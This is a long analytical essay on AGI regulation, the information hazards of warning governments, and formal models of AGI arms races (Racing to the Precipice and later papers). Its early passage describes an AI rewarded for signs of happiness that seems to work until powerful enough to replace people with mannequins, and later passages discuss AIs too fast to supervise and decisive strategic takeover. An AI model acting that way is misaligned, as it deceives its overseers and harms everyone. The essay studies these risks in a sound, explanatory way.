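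Hibbard offered two ways to enforce the rule. Under the stricter one, only a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project could develop learning machines above the limit. Under the milder one, private projects could get licences, but inspectors would join their design teams and the designers would have to prove that they complied.

He also wanted to control the supply of computing power, because chips are everywhere but few factories make them. Any chip with more than a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the limit would stop working in a large cluster unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. Alternatively, manufacturers could sell such chips only to inspected computing centres. Police would recruit informers among outlaw developers, and treaties would set up an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. Hibbard listed events that could defeat the plan, such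 as a project reaching human-level intelligence with only 10¹¹ operations a second, or Saddam Hussein buying a million PlayStation 2 consoles.

Yudkowsky attacked the part about happiness, arguing that an AI rewarded for signs of happiness could drug everyone, or replace people with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" that displayed the right signs. He said the AI would seem to work perfectly until it was powerful enough to do this. Hibbard answered that a truly intelligent machine would learn to connect happiness with family, freedom, health and friends. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice delighted him, but he had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

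Hibbard's analogy fails because he loved his wife, not just the sound of her voice, whereas his rule would make the signs of happiness the AI's only reward. An AI could understand perfectly well what people mean by happiness and still have no reason to prefer it to the signs. Yudkowsky reports in *Magical Categories* that Hibbard later argued a superintelligent AI would certainly not mistake tiny pictures of smiling faces for people. That reply doesn't address an AI that sees correctly but wants the wrong thing.

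However, Yudkowsky's objection applied to little else in the draft. Licences, embedded inspectors and chip controls do not depend on the clause about happiness, and a government could use them to stop a project it thought unsafe without prescribing an AI's goal. Yudkowsky even remarked that he would prohibit Hibbard's design if he were given to passing regulations. He wasn't seriously proposing a law, but forbidding one design known to be dangerous is easier than specifying a safe one.

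### Whether legislators would write bad rules

In 2003 neither man could point to a law on AGI that had worked or failed. Yudkowsky relied on proposals he had heard in conversation and a general impression that fear of technology often defeats good engineering. Hibbard relied on the precedent of nuclear power, where he thought officials had shown they could judge complicated designs. Hibbard's own draft was probably the best evidence for Yudkowsky's side, because a scientist who took the danger seriously had written a rule that would have made a dangerous design compulsory. The hearing, however, suggested that Congress was more likely to do nothing.

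Legislators have since written specific, enforceable rules. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could impose fines. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect in January 2027.

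None of these laws resembles Asimov's. Legislators mostly told companies to test, disclose and report, and left them to work out how to make AI safe. Yudkowsky was wrong that the only enforceable rules would be compulsory restraints built into the machine. But he might have been right if Congress had legislated in 2003. By the time these laws passed, AI companies had published safety plans that legislators could use as a model, and had lobbied hard over the wording.

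The laws are too new for anyone to know whether they meet the other half of his challenge, that the rule should improve the chances of a safe outcome. A company could file every report on time without knowing how to control the AI it was building, which is close to what Yudkowsky meant by code that only looks modular.

Numerical limits also become outdated quickly. Hibbard set his limit at 10¹⁵ operations a second so that it would cover only machines well above human intelligence, but by the mid-2020s a single high-end AI chip could perform roughly that many. The newer laws instead count all the operations used in training. A machine running at Hibbard's limit would take more than 300 years to reach the European threshold.

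### Whether careless developers would escape

A sensible rule can still do harm if only careful developers obey it. Yudkowsky argued that if society considered all AI research irresponsible, or outlawed it, the leading project would more likely belong to a fringe group or a rogue state that cared less about safety. He offered no example from another technology. He also estimated that making an AI friendly would take less than a tenth as many programming hours as the rest of the work. If so, a well-designed safety rule would have added very little work to a careful project, and the heavy burden he feared would have come mainly from badly designed rules.

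Hibbard thought that the law would slow outlaws more than anyone else, because they would have to hide their computers, their staff and their use of networks. He expected machine intelligence to appear first in huge, conspicuous facilities, and so far he has been right. The most capable models come from large companies with enormous data centres, which regulators can easily find. But later developers can often reach the same abilities with less computing power, so regulators who can find the first dangerous AI may not be able to find later ones.

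A ban might also drive the work abroad or into secrecy. Yudkowsky's example was human cloning, where researchers were already announcing projects despite public hostility. He admitted that a backlash might keep cloning rare, expensive and confined to a few countries. That would satisfy people who mainly want to prevent cloning from becoming common, but a single AGI could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Careful developers could leave too. In 2000, Yudkowsky said that his own project might move to Australia or China.

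Hibbard called the prospect of countries without regulation "a disturbing problem". He hoped democracies, being richer and increasingly used to working together, would build a safe AI before anyone else built a dangerous one. He was less worried about secrecy, because he thought an open society such as the United States had too many whistle-blowers to hide an intelligent machine for long. At the April hearing, Peterson had warned Congress that China was spending about $300 million on nanotechnology and paying its scientists much less than America did. She agreed that research in countries with weaker safety concerns was worth watching. Her figures concerned nanotechnology and did not show whether American rules would move any work to China. The legal scholar John McGinnis later raised a similar doubt about arms control for AI.

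## The fear that warnings would show governments a prize

Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued about whether a government could restrain AI projects without doing harm. A government that took a warning seriously could also start its own project. Suppose that in 2008 an American defence official reads that a machine smarter than people could end human life. If she believes this, she must also believe that the machine would be extremely powerful. She may doubt that its builders would lose control of it, since engineers usually control what they build, so what she mostly remembers is its power. Then she wonders what would happen if China built the machine first, and asks for money for an American programme. Chinese officials hear about it and start their own, and both sides skip safety work to save time.

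The official could also take the danger seriously and do the same thing. If she trusts American engineers more than Chinese ones, a greater danger gives her a stronger reason to want the Americans to go first. Campaigners could try to prevent the first reaction by talking more about the danger and less about the power, but that would not prevent the second and might encourage it.

### Attention hazards

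The risk that a true warning will do this kind of harm is called an information hazard. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, listed the ways in which spreading true information can hurt people or help someone hurt them. An idea hazard arises when a general idea is dangerous even without details. For example, a capable physicist might need only the idea of using nuclear fission in a bomb. An attention hazard arises when drawing attention to a potent idea increases the risk, even if the idea is already public.

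Bostrom argued that an adversary has countless ways to do harm and must search for the best one. If a country's experts talk mainly about defending against viruses, they may tell its enemies that viruses are more promising than chemicals or explosives. Similarly, a defence ministry in 2008 could have spent its research money on lasers, missiles, drones or code-breaking. Its officials might all have seen films about intelligent machines without considering AGI as something to fund. A warning from serious scientists could have led them to give AGI a higher priority.

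Bostrom did not recommend silence. He wrote that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary may infer that the idea is valuable, and that secrecy often serves the people who keep the secrets. He said he was cataloguing the harms of information without weighing them against its benefits. In the same paper he wrote openly that AI might one day surpass human intelligence and "thereby become extremely powerful".

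He also gave a reason for a leading country not to hurry. If its discoveries leak to rivals, a faster programme may not widen its lead and may only give everyone more destructive weapons sooner. A country with a great advantage in conventional arms might therefore be worse off if it invented a fission bomb long before its enemies could have. An official who understood this might have refused to fund an early AGI programme, but only if she felt sure that no rival was close.

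### West Point and the first papers on an AI arms race

The earliest direct evidence of how soldiers reacted to the argument is a footnote in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosophical analysis of the intelligence explosion. David Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was that people would choose not to build the machines that could cause one, or would stop others from building them. He had discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers, where someone asked whether the military or another part of the government might try to prevent superhuman AI because of the risks. The consensus was that they would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first.

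Chalmers added that one might expect an arms race once people understood what an intelligence explosion could do. He had heard the argument that American AI would carry risks for the US government, but Chinese AI would carry far greater ones. The cadets recognized the danger but still thought it safer for their own side to go ahead. However, cadets and their teachers do not set policy. They were also discussing whether to prevent AI, not whether to fund it, and the arms race was Chalmers's inference.

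Chalmers described the discussion again on a philosophy podcast in May 2010, and a LessWrong member picked out the idea that if the Singularity was not American it would be Chinese. The member expected politicians to take up the subject before long. He asked whether the Singularity Institute could stay out of political struggles once "people like Sarah Palin" took it seriously, and whether the government would let it keep working unsupervised. He also feared that politicians and the military would encourage people to build a self-improving AI as fast as possible to keep it from the Chinese. At least one person near the institute had this whole fear at the time, so people did not just remember it that way later. Another member replied that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was already funding a fair amount of AI research.

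Meanwhile, the Singularity Institute's own researchers were writing publicly about arms races. Several authors had called for regulation to slow AI down, and others had replied that competition between countries would defeat such regulation, as it had defeated efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Carl Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) examined how AI differed from the nuclear case. Two years later, Shulman and Stuart Armstrong set out the differences in the summary of a longer paper.

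Shulman and Armstrong argued that an intelligence explosion could upset the balance between great powers. They did not expect drones and other automated weapons to do so, because a country that lagged slightly could still rely on its nuclear weapons. But if AI sped up research enormously, rivals who were months behind would be many generations of technology behind, and the leader might be able to disarm even nuclear powers safely. A state might therefore launch an "AI Manhattan Project" to gain sole access to advanced AI for a few months or years. Leads of that length were normal in the nuclear race. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and spies had helped the Soviet Union get its bomb sooner.

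They also thought that competition would push states to take risks. A developer could speed up its research by giving its AIs more computing power, but the AIs would then work too fast, or in too many copies, for people to supervise in detail. An accident would threaten everyone, while the winner would keep most of the benefits. The states most optimistic about the risks would therefore tend to take the lead.

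Shulman and Armstrong thought states would gain more from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, but would find compliance harder to verify. AI research requires only skilled people and computers, rather than the rare materials and large, recognisable equipment needed for a bomb, so inspectors would have to monitor scientists and machines throughout every country that signed. Violations would also be hard to punish, because a state that secretly achieved an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore sanctions.

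Someone worried about attention hazards could object that this summary describes the prize better than most warnings did. An official who read it would learn that a short lead could be worth more than a nuclear arsenal, but also that the winner might die with everyone else and that a treaty on AGI would serve her country better than a nuclear treaty had. It is hard to explain why states should cooperate over AGI without saying what they might otherwise fight over.

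### A reader who wanted government money for AI

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, had read Joy's essay and the Singularity Institute's *Creating Friendly AI* before he wrote *Accelerating AI* (2010). He accepted that machines might surpass human intelligence by the middle of the century, but like Joy's earlier critics, he thought relinquishment would leave AI development to hostile states. He added that inspectors would find AI even harder to police than nuclear weapons, since researchers could work on it in a garage. He also argued that even scientists who kept Joy's proposed oath could not know which discoveries would eventually lead to dangerous AI.

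McGinnis agreed with Yudkowsky that AI need not want to dominate people, but concluded that the threat to human survival was manageable. He conceded that an AI indifferent to human welfare could still do harm, but thought programmers could make it take human values into account, which Yudkowsky considered the hardest part of the problem. McGinnis wanted the government to fund research on friendly AI through panels of scientists, much as the National Institutes of Health funds medicine. The programme would start small and grow if it worked. He noted that the Singularity Institute seemed to want the government to stay out, but argued that friendly AI needed public support to beat less friendly versions.

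McGinnis had read the institute's own work, and he discounted the danger of AI while accepting that it would be powerful. He also worried about foreign rivals and asked for government money, so his response was very close to the feared sequence. But he wanted a modest, openly reviewed programme in which every project had to include safeguards, which would probably have made AGI safer. He also supported American development of robotic weapons, though he treated them as separate from AI that could displace humanity.

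### Tomasik's question

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's essay *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, asked whether people should talk about AI arms races. He wrote it in December 2013 and last updated it in February 2016, so some of its arguments may be later additions. Tomasik expected governments to eventually take control of AI development, because no powerful military would leave such a technology in private hands. He thought hostile governments would skimp on safety to win, and cited *Racing to the Precipice*, a formal model of such a race.

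A friend had given Tomasik the main argument for silence. If the idea of an AI arms race became widely known, governments might take it more seriously and start the race earlier, which would leave less time for work on Friendly AI. Tomasik quoted Chalmers's footnote in support. He also mentioned the unilateralist's curse: when several people can each release something harmful, the one who most underestimates the harm decides for everybody. If ten people know a dangerous idea, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one will publish it (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Anyone tempted to speak should therefore give extra weight to the doubts of others.

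Staying quiet about the race would also have had less of a downside than staying quiet about AI as a whole. Tomasik pointed out that people could promote international cooperation for other reasons, without mentioning AI. If governments did become interested, private developers might speed up too.

He gave five reasons for thinking that open discussion was not very risky:

- Governments and cinema audiences already knew about extremely powerful AI, so nobody could contain the basic idea.
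- Governments cannot work out inspections or limits for a technology unless they know what it is.
- Governments that think about AGI decades in advance are more likely to cooperate and less likely to panic. Most AI research was public, so a country would lose little by waiting while it negotiated.
- Experts on other arms races seemed happy to discuss them in public. Tomasik had heard the objection only from his friend, though he admitted that people who shared it might have kept quiet.
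- A specific danger is a more persuasive argument for global cooperation than a general wish for peace.

He added that a race between governments might be better than one among a dozen private developers, because two governments can negotiate with each other and restrain companies. He leaned towards speaking out, but called this a gut feeling and said he was open to changing his mind. He thought a mistake either way was unlikely to be disastrous, since all the material was already public somewhere.

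Public information can still do harm when someone makes it more prominent, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. This undermines the first of Tomasik's reasons and this last one. The second and third are much stronger. States cannot sign a treaty about something their diplomats have never discussed, so complete silence would rule out a treaty, the best way of avoiding a race. And a government in 2013 could have gained little by hurrying. But this third reason depends on AGI being far away. If people stay silent until it is near, officials will have less time to negotiate and more to gain from going first when they hear the warning.

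Tomasik also posted the essay on LessWrong, under the title *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*. One reader asked whether he had really just published an idea when the main open question was whether to discuss it in public. Tomasik answered that he had first asked in two private conversations, where the general view was in favour of sharing it on the forum. He wanted a careful consensus before anyone tried to bring it to governments' attention. Another reader thought that governments were still noticing the internet and might overlook AGI until it was too late for them to act, and that people should probably encourage this.

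A third wrote that nobody can warn of the dangers of AI "without bragging of their power". He could not decide whether a warning would make a disastrous AI more or less likely, so he settled on warning only people who already showed an interest in AI. He clearly chose this quiet approach because of the problem in the official's story, though he was one anonymous commenter and did not speak for any organisation.

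### Szilárd, Einstein and the atomic bomb

The best-known case of a warning that helped to start a weapons programme is the letter Albert Einstein sent to President Franklin Roosevelt in 1939, at the instigation of the physicist Leó Szilárd. By 1934 Szilárd had patented the nuclear chain reaction and foreseen its use in explosives. According to AI Impacts, he offered the patent to the British War Office to keep it secret, and by 1936 the British military had accepted it. People interested in AI risk cited him as someone who had foreseen a dangerous technology and made it safer. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presented a 72-page case study by Katja Grace that examined whether this account was true and whether it held lessons for advanced AI.

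Early in 1939, soon after chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, Szilárd asked other physicists not to publish results that pointed towards a chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris declined and published. That April, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about the possibility of a nuclear explosive. Szilárd then persuaded Einstein to warn Roosevelt that Germany might be working on a bomb. Einstein's letter, dated 2 August 1939, eventually led to the Manhattan Project, according to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*.

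Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Bostrom describes the fear that Hitler would get one first as reasonable at the time but unfounded. The physicist Richard Feynman later thought he had been right to join the project because of that fear, but wrong not to reconsider once Germany had clearly failed. By 1945 Szilárd himself was opposing the use of the bomb on Japan and warning of an arms race with the Soviet Union, but he could not stop either. A warning about a rival can therefore start a programme that continues after the rival has dropped out, and the person who gave the warning may be unable to control it.

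The letter did less on its own than the story suggests. Roosevelt set up a committee, which spent $6,000 on its first experiments and moved slowly. The large programme began only after British scientists reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible and might be ready in time to affect the war. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom Grace interviewed for her study, raised the question of Einstein's importance in a 2014 blog post called *A bomb without Einstein?*. If the British report mattered more, officials respond less to warnings than to evidence that a technology can be built, and nobody had such evidence for AGI in the 2000s.

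Szilárd also had a different aim from someone campaigning openly about AI. He sent a private letter to a head of government, named a particular enemy, and wanted his own side to do more nuclear research. The AI-risk circle was considering public warnings about accidents, and a campaigner would have asked for less research or more careful research. The precedent is a good reason not to tell a president that China is about to build AGI, but a much weaker reason not to tell the public that AGI could kill everyone.

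Shulman and Armstrong pointed out that the history of the bomb is also weak evidence of how leaders treat the risk of destroying everyone by accident. Scientists on the Manhattan Project had considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere, but their informal calculations suggested this was extremely improbable. Their leaders therefore never had to weigh a decisive weapon against a serious chance of killing all of humanity. More generally, Toby Ord of FHI (2022) compared the history of the bomb to another traveller's account of a nearby country, which can alert readers to dangers but will not serve as a map.

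### Al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons

A memo from al-Qaeda is a purer example of an attention hazard. The journalist Alan Cullison found it on a computer he bought in Kabul in late 2001. In the memo, written in April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri said that his side had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how easy they were to make. Al-Qaeda later set up a small anthrax programme but apparently never produced a usable weapon.

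Biological weapons were already publicly known in 1999. Western officials and experts had been warning their own citizens about them, and an enemy who was listening learned which weapon the West feared. But the memo is only one man's explanation of his interest, and he may have wanted to persuade his colleagues that the weapons were worth the effort. He could also have learned about them from the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

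Zawahiri was impressed by warnings that the weapons were cheap and easy to make. People who warned about AGI didn't claim this, since nobody knew how to make one. Terrorists also want weapons because they kill people, so a more frightening warning makes a weapon more attractive to them. A government wants power over its rivals, but has no use for a machine that would kill its own citizens. If officials believed the whole warning, including the risk of losing control, they would have a reason for caution that al-Qaeda lacked.

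### Whether silence could have worked

The circle could not have kept the idea of superhuman AI from governments. In 1968, audiences had watched a computer turn on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Kurzweil and Moravec had written popular books, Joy had spent a week on television, and Kurzweil had told a congressional committee in 2003 that machines would surpass people within a few decades. McGinnis cited two 2009 *New York Times* articles, one about machines overtaking human intelligence and one that discussed computerised warfare. The economist James Miller's 2012 book *Singularity Rising* described an American president launching a thousand hydrogen bombs at China to stop it from activating an AI.

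Keeping quiet only about arms races would not have helped much either, because soldiers who heard that a machine could change the balance of power could work out for themselves that another country might want it. The people Chalmers met at West Point thought of a foreign rival as soon as they discussed the risks.

Governments had also competed over AI without any warning about extinction. When Japan announced its Fifth Generation project to build intelligent computers in the early 1980s, the United States and Britain feared falling behind and funded large programmes of their own. None of the three countries came close to AGI, because the science needed to build it was missing.

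A better argument for silence assumes that officials know about AGI but find it ridiculous. A LessWrong member made this argument in 2017, after the warnings by Hawking and Musk, so it is not evidence of what anyone thought in the 2000s. He suggested that AGI seemed nerdy and unrealistic as long as the public connected it with the *Terminator* films, but that an arms race would start sooner if people came to believe that whoever built it first could take over the world. He was not sure he believed this, because a more respectable subject would also attract researchers and government money for safety.

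One member replied to him that campaigners were spreading awareness of the risk, not of the capability, and asked how anyone knew that better-informed politicians would choose a race over cooperation. He thought the benefits of awareness were clear and the harm speculative. Another answered that atomic scientists had campaigned publicly after the war and had not prevented the nuclear arms race, though he accepted that this was a single case. He thought one could educate AGI researchers and leave everyone else alone. A third doubted that LessWrong could change how the public saw AI, in which case its members had no decision to make.

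The argument from ridicule fits the record before 2013 fairly well. Officials had heard of superhuman AI many times, and no government is known to have started a serious AGI programme because of it. But this also suggests that one more warning from a small institute would have been harmless, unless it was much more convincing than the films. The circle wanted to be more convincing, because it needed AI researchers to take the danger seriously. Governments take advice from AI researchers, so officials were unlikely to keep laughing for long once the researchers were persuaded.

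## A formal model of the race to build AGI

Anyone who fears that a warning could start a race must also believe that racing developers cut back on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models when developers would do so and by how much. FHI issued the paper as a technical report, and MIRI announced that Shulman had contributed to it while a research fellow there, so both of the circle's main institutes were involved. The paper doesn't discuss publicity, but it identifies the conditions that make a race dangerous, so we can ask which of them public alarm would worsen.

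### The teams and their payoffs

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AGI. Each has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AGI works properly with a probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

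For example, suppose team A has a capability of 0.9 and team B has 0.6, and both choose a safety level of 0.8. A wins with a score of 0.1 to B's −0.2, and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. B could have won by choosing a safety level just below 0.5, but the chance of disaster would then have been slightly above 50 per cent.

A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, so *μ* measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. If *μ* is 10, the most capable team will usually win however careful it is, but if *μ* is 0.1, the team that takes the most risk usually will.

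Each team values the possible outcomes as follows:

- 1 if its own AGI works properly
- 1 − *e* if a rival's AGI works properly
- 0 if the winner's AGI causes a disaster

The number *e* is the enmity between the teams. It ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. If the disaster is human extinction, *e* = 1 is an extreme attitude, since the team would be indifferent between losing the race and everyone dying. Armstrong and colleagues left out values above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe success.

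They then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. They did this for three cases, in which teams know everyone's capability, only their own, or nobody's.

### When every team knows who is ahead

If capabilities are public, only the two ablest teams matter. Call the gap between them Δ and the leader's safety level *s*. To overtake, the runner-up has to choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ. It then wins, and its AGI works with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so that is also what overtaking is worth to it. If it stays behind, the leader's AGI works with probability *s*, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the runner-up. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

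(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, or equivalently *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing its place, so it chooses

*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. In the example, A leads B by 0.3. If enmity is 1, A can set its safety level no higher than 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity is 0.5, A can raise its safety level to 0.6, and the chance falls to 40 per cent. If enmity is 0.3 or less, A can take every precaution.

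The overall risk is the average risk across all possible gaps. With two teams and *μ* = 1, the average gap is 1/3. If enmity is 1, the leader's safety level equals the gap, so the chance of disaster is 2/3. Adding a third team shrinks the average gap between the top two to 1/4 and raises the risk to 3/4. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is twice the gap, reaching complete safety when the gap is at least 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time. The risk is then 5/12, or about 42 per cent.

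### When capabilities are secret

A team that knows only its own capability *x* must guess how strong its rivals are. In equilibrium it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) or 1, whichever is smaller. Weak teams take the biggest risks because they have little chance of winning otherwise. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each chooses a safety level of half its capability. The winner's capability averages 2/3, so its safety level averages 1/3 and the risk is again 2/3.

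Teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, all choose the same safety level, *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller. The paper compares them to the AI researchers of 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AGI would be to build. Such a team can't tell whether lowering its safety level will win it the race or only add danger to a race it would have won anyway.

The formulas give these risks of disaster:

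| Teams | Enmity *e* | *μ* | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues found this surprising and called it the "curse of too much information". If teams do know their own capabilities, whether they should also know their rivals' depends on the race. Secrecy is safer when ability matters a great deal, because the winner then takes big risks only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak. When capabilities are public, one close rival is enough to make the winner take risks.

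Adding teams usually increases the risk, but it lowers the risk if teams know only their own capability and *μ* is high, because the winner among many teams is less likely to have low capability.

### What public alarm could change

Alarm could add teams, for instance by prompting a government or a worried investor to start a project. In the example with *μ* = 1, enmity of 1 and public capabilities, going from two teams to three raises the risk from 67 to 75 per cent. Alarm could also raise enmity, if politicians came to describe AGI as a weapon that China must not get first. With two teams, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk from 42 to 67 per cent, a much larger effect than adding a third team.

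Alarmed rivals might also start to spy on each other. Spying raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent in the last row of the table, but lowers it from 56 to 42 per cent in the row above. Someone who wanted to keep quiet to prevent spying would therefore have to know what kind of race was coming.

All these changes could also happen in reverse. Armstrong and colleagues recommended that teams build trust, share discoveries, merge or agree on common aims, and summed up the advice as "Friendly teams make friendly AIs." Governments that fear the same disaster have an additional reason to do these things. The model doesn't determine whether alarm makes rivals more or less hostile, which requires other evidence. Its percentages also depend on simplifying assumptions, such as that each unit of safety reduces speed by exactly one unit, so they are not forecasts.

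### Why the model can't settle whether to warn

The teams in the model already know that skimping on precautions risks a disaster, and exactly how large the risk is. Since the main purpose of a warning is to tell developers this, the model leaves out the main benefit of warning but can represent several of the possible harms.

The value of a warning depends on what developers believed before they heard it, as a change to the example shows. Suppose that two teams with an enmity of 1 both believe that AGI cannot cause a disaster. Precautions would then only slow them down, so both choose a safety level of 0, and disaster is certain. A warning that both teams believed would lower the risk from 100 to 67 per cent. If it also brought in a third team, the risk would be 75 per cent, which is still lower than without the warning. This example is as extreme as the original one, because real developers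 take some precautions for commercial reasons.

One reader made a related objection in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper. Each team in the model chooses its precautions once and keeps them until somebody builds AGI. The reader thought a real laboratory might become far more careful once its leaders believed that their current or upcoming work threatened humanity's survival. If so, a team that learned it was close to AGI might slow down, and teams' knowledge of their own progress would make the race safer.

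A warning can also attract researchers who find easier ways to make AGI safe, but in the 2013 model the difficulty of making AGI safe never changes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a more recent model of two players racing to AGI, has a similar limitation, since it takes as given the speed at which the players learn to make AGI safe. The 2013 model also doesn't allow teams to stay out of the race or governments to stop it.

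### Luck and hype

Later researchers have mostly questioned the results about information. In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck in a race between two states. A state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If the lead is 0.1, the leader's chance of winning is 52 per cent at *m* = 1 and 99 per cent at *m* = 50. As *m* grows without limit, the results approach those of the 2013 model.

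Emery-Xu and colleagues found that when capabilities are public knowledge, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close cut corners to win. The harmful effect is stronger only when the race is highly decisive. In their main simulation, with enmity set at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness (*m*) is above about 6 and safer when it is below. Luck matters more in less decisive races, so even close rivals gain little by cutting corners. States that don't know their own capability are still at least as safe as states that know only their own.

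Their best historical illustration is the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles but kept the real number secret. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. In the space race, by contrast, the Soviet Union showed its capability by launching Sputnik in October 1957, and the Americans hurried to launch their own satellite within four months. These cases make both effects plausible, but they don't test the theory, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations and the number of missiles a country builds doesn't measure its precautions.

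Enmity in the model can be high because two states are old rivals, or because the technology is so powerful that losing would be ruinous. A campaigner who stresses the power of AGI could therefore raise enmity even between states that get on well. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cautioned that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could make states believe the race was more decisive than it was, and so take unnecessary risks.

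*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of two states that can race or pause. States are more inclined to race when they are certain that superintelligence is possible. Moderate doubt makes a pause rational in more situations, because neither state can be sure that anyone would win. Both papers give campaigners a reason not to describe AGI as certain or imminent.

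The 2013 result that a larger lead makes the leader safer doesn't hold in every model either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile state that has fallen behind holds back a risky technology until it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the result, a larger gap makes the race more dangerous when enmity is high.

### Seeing a rival stop

Teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions once and simultaneously, so none can respond to another's restraint. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each of two firms keeps improving its technology until it decides to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits grows as the leading firm advances, and disappears once both have stopped.

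If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither will race past a certain point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and will then prefer to stop as well. If the rival is slow to notice, the firm that stops falls behind while the race and the danger continue. When detection is slow enough, both firms may race until there is a disaster, although they could also settle on stopping. So if alarm leads states to monitor each other, the effect depends partly on what they monitor. A state may become reckless if it learns that a rival is close behind, but it may feel confident enough to stop if it sees the rival do so.

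The outcome also depends on trust. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm thinks its rival might be irrational and never stop. Both firms race until disaster if trust is very low, while two rational firms will probably stop if it is high. At levels in between, faster detection can do harm because each firm is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. As monitoring improves, it can therefore wreck an agreement to stop together before it becomes very fast and makes it worthwhile for one firm to stop alone.

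In the model, a warning that firms believe could either shorten or prolong the race. If the danger is greater at every level of technology, the point beyond which neither firm will go comes earlier. But if a dangerous technology, once built, leaves a risk that stopping cannot remove, a higher risk prolongs the race, because firms that already expect disaster have little left to protect. A campaigner who convinced developers that they were probably doomed whatever they did might therefore make them less careful.

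### How many rivals, and which ones

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that a race between two rivals is the most reckless and that adding rivals makes it less so. In his model, catastrophe depends on the least cautious player, and each player's share of the prize depends on the strength of its technology. With more players, relaxing safety slightly is less likely to change who wins. The result holds when players fear catastrophe more than they want to win.

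A year later Polborn and two colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with different assumptions. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a fixed pool of resources, with each splitting its share between speed and safety. With more firms, more of the pool goes into speed, and the risk of doom rises. An additional competitor can still help if it is cautious. In UChicago Harris's account of the paper (2026), the researchers explain that a public project devoted to safety could encourage private firms to take more care. A warning that drew a government into AGI development could thus make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on what the government built.

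The same model could explain why company leaders might warn about AGI and race to build it anyway. If others are racing, a firm that drops out will still suffer any disaster they cause, so it may as well try to win. But competition can also slow firms down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes markets in which firms delay because they would rather learn from their rivals' experiments.

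In the model in Polborn's earlier paper, all players end up equally reckless, and the player who most wants to win determines how reckless they are. A warning that convinced every developer except that one would therefore not make the race any safer, but a law that bound all of them could.

All these models also assume that developers weigh risks and benefits rationally. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) raises doubts about this. When people played an AI race game, their unsafe choices depended on the state of the competition, not on the size of the risk or their own attitude to risk. If developers behave the same way, telling them that the danger is greater than they thought might change little while they are behind. But the players risked only their own results in a game, whereas an AGI developer who believed a warning would be risking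 everyone's lives, including his family's.

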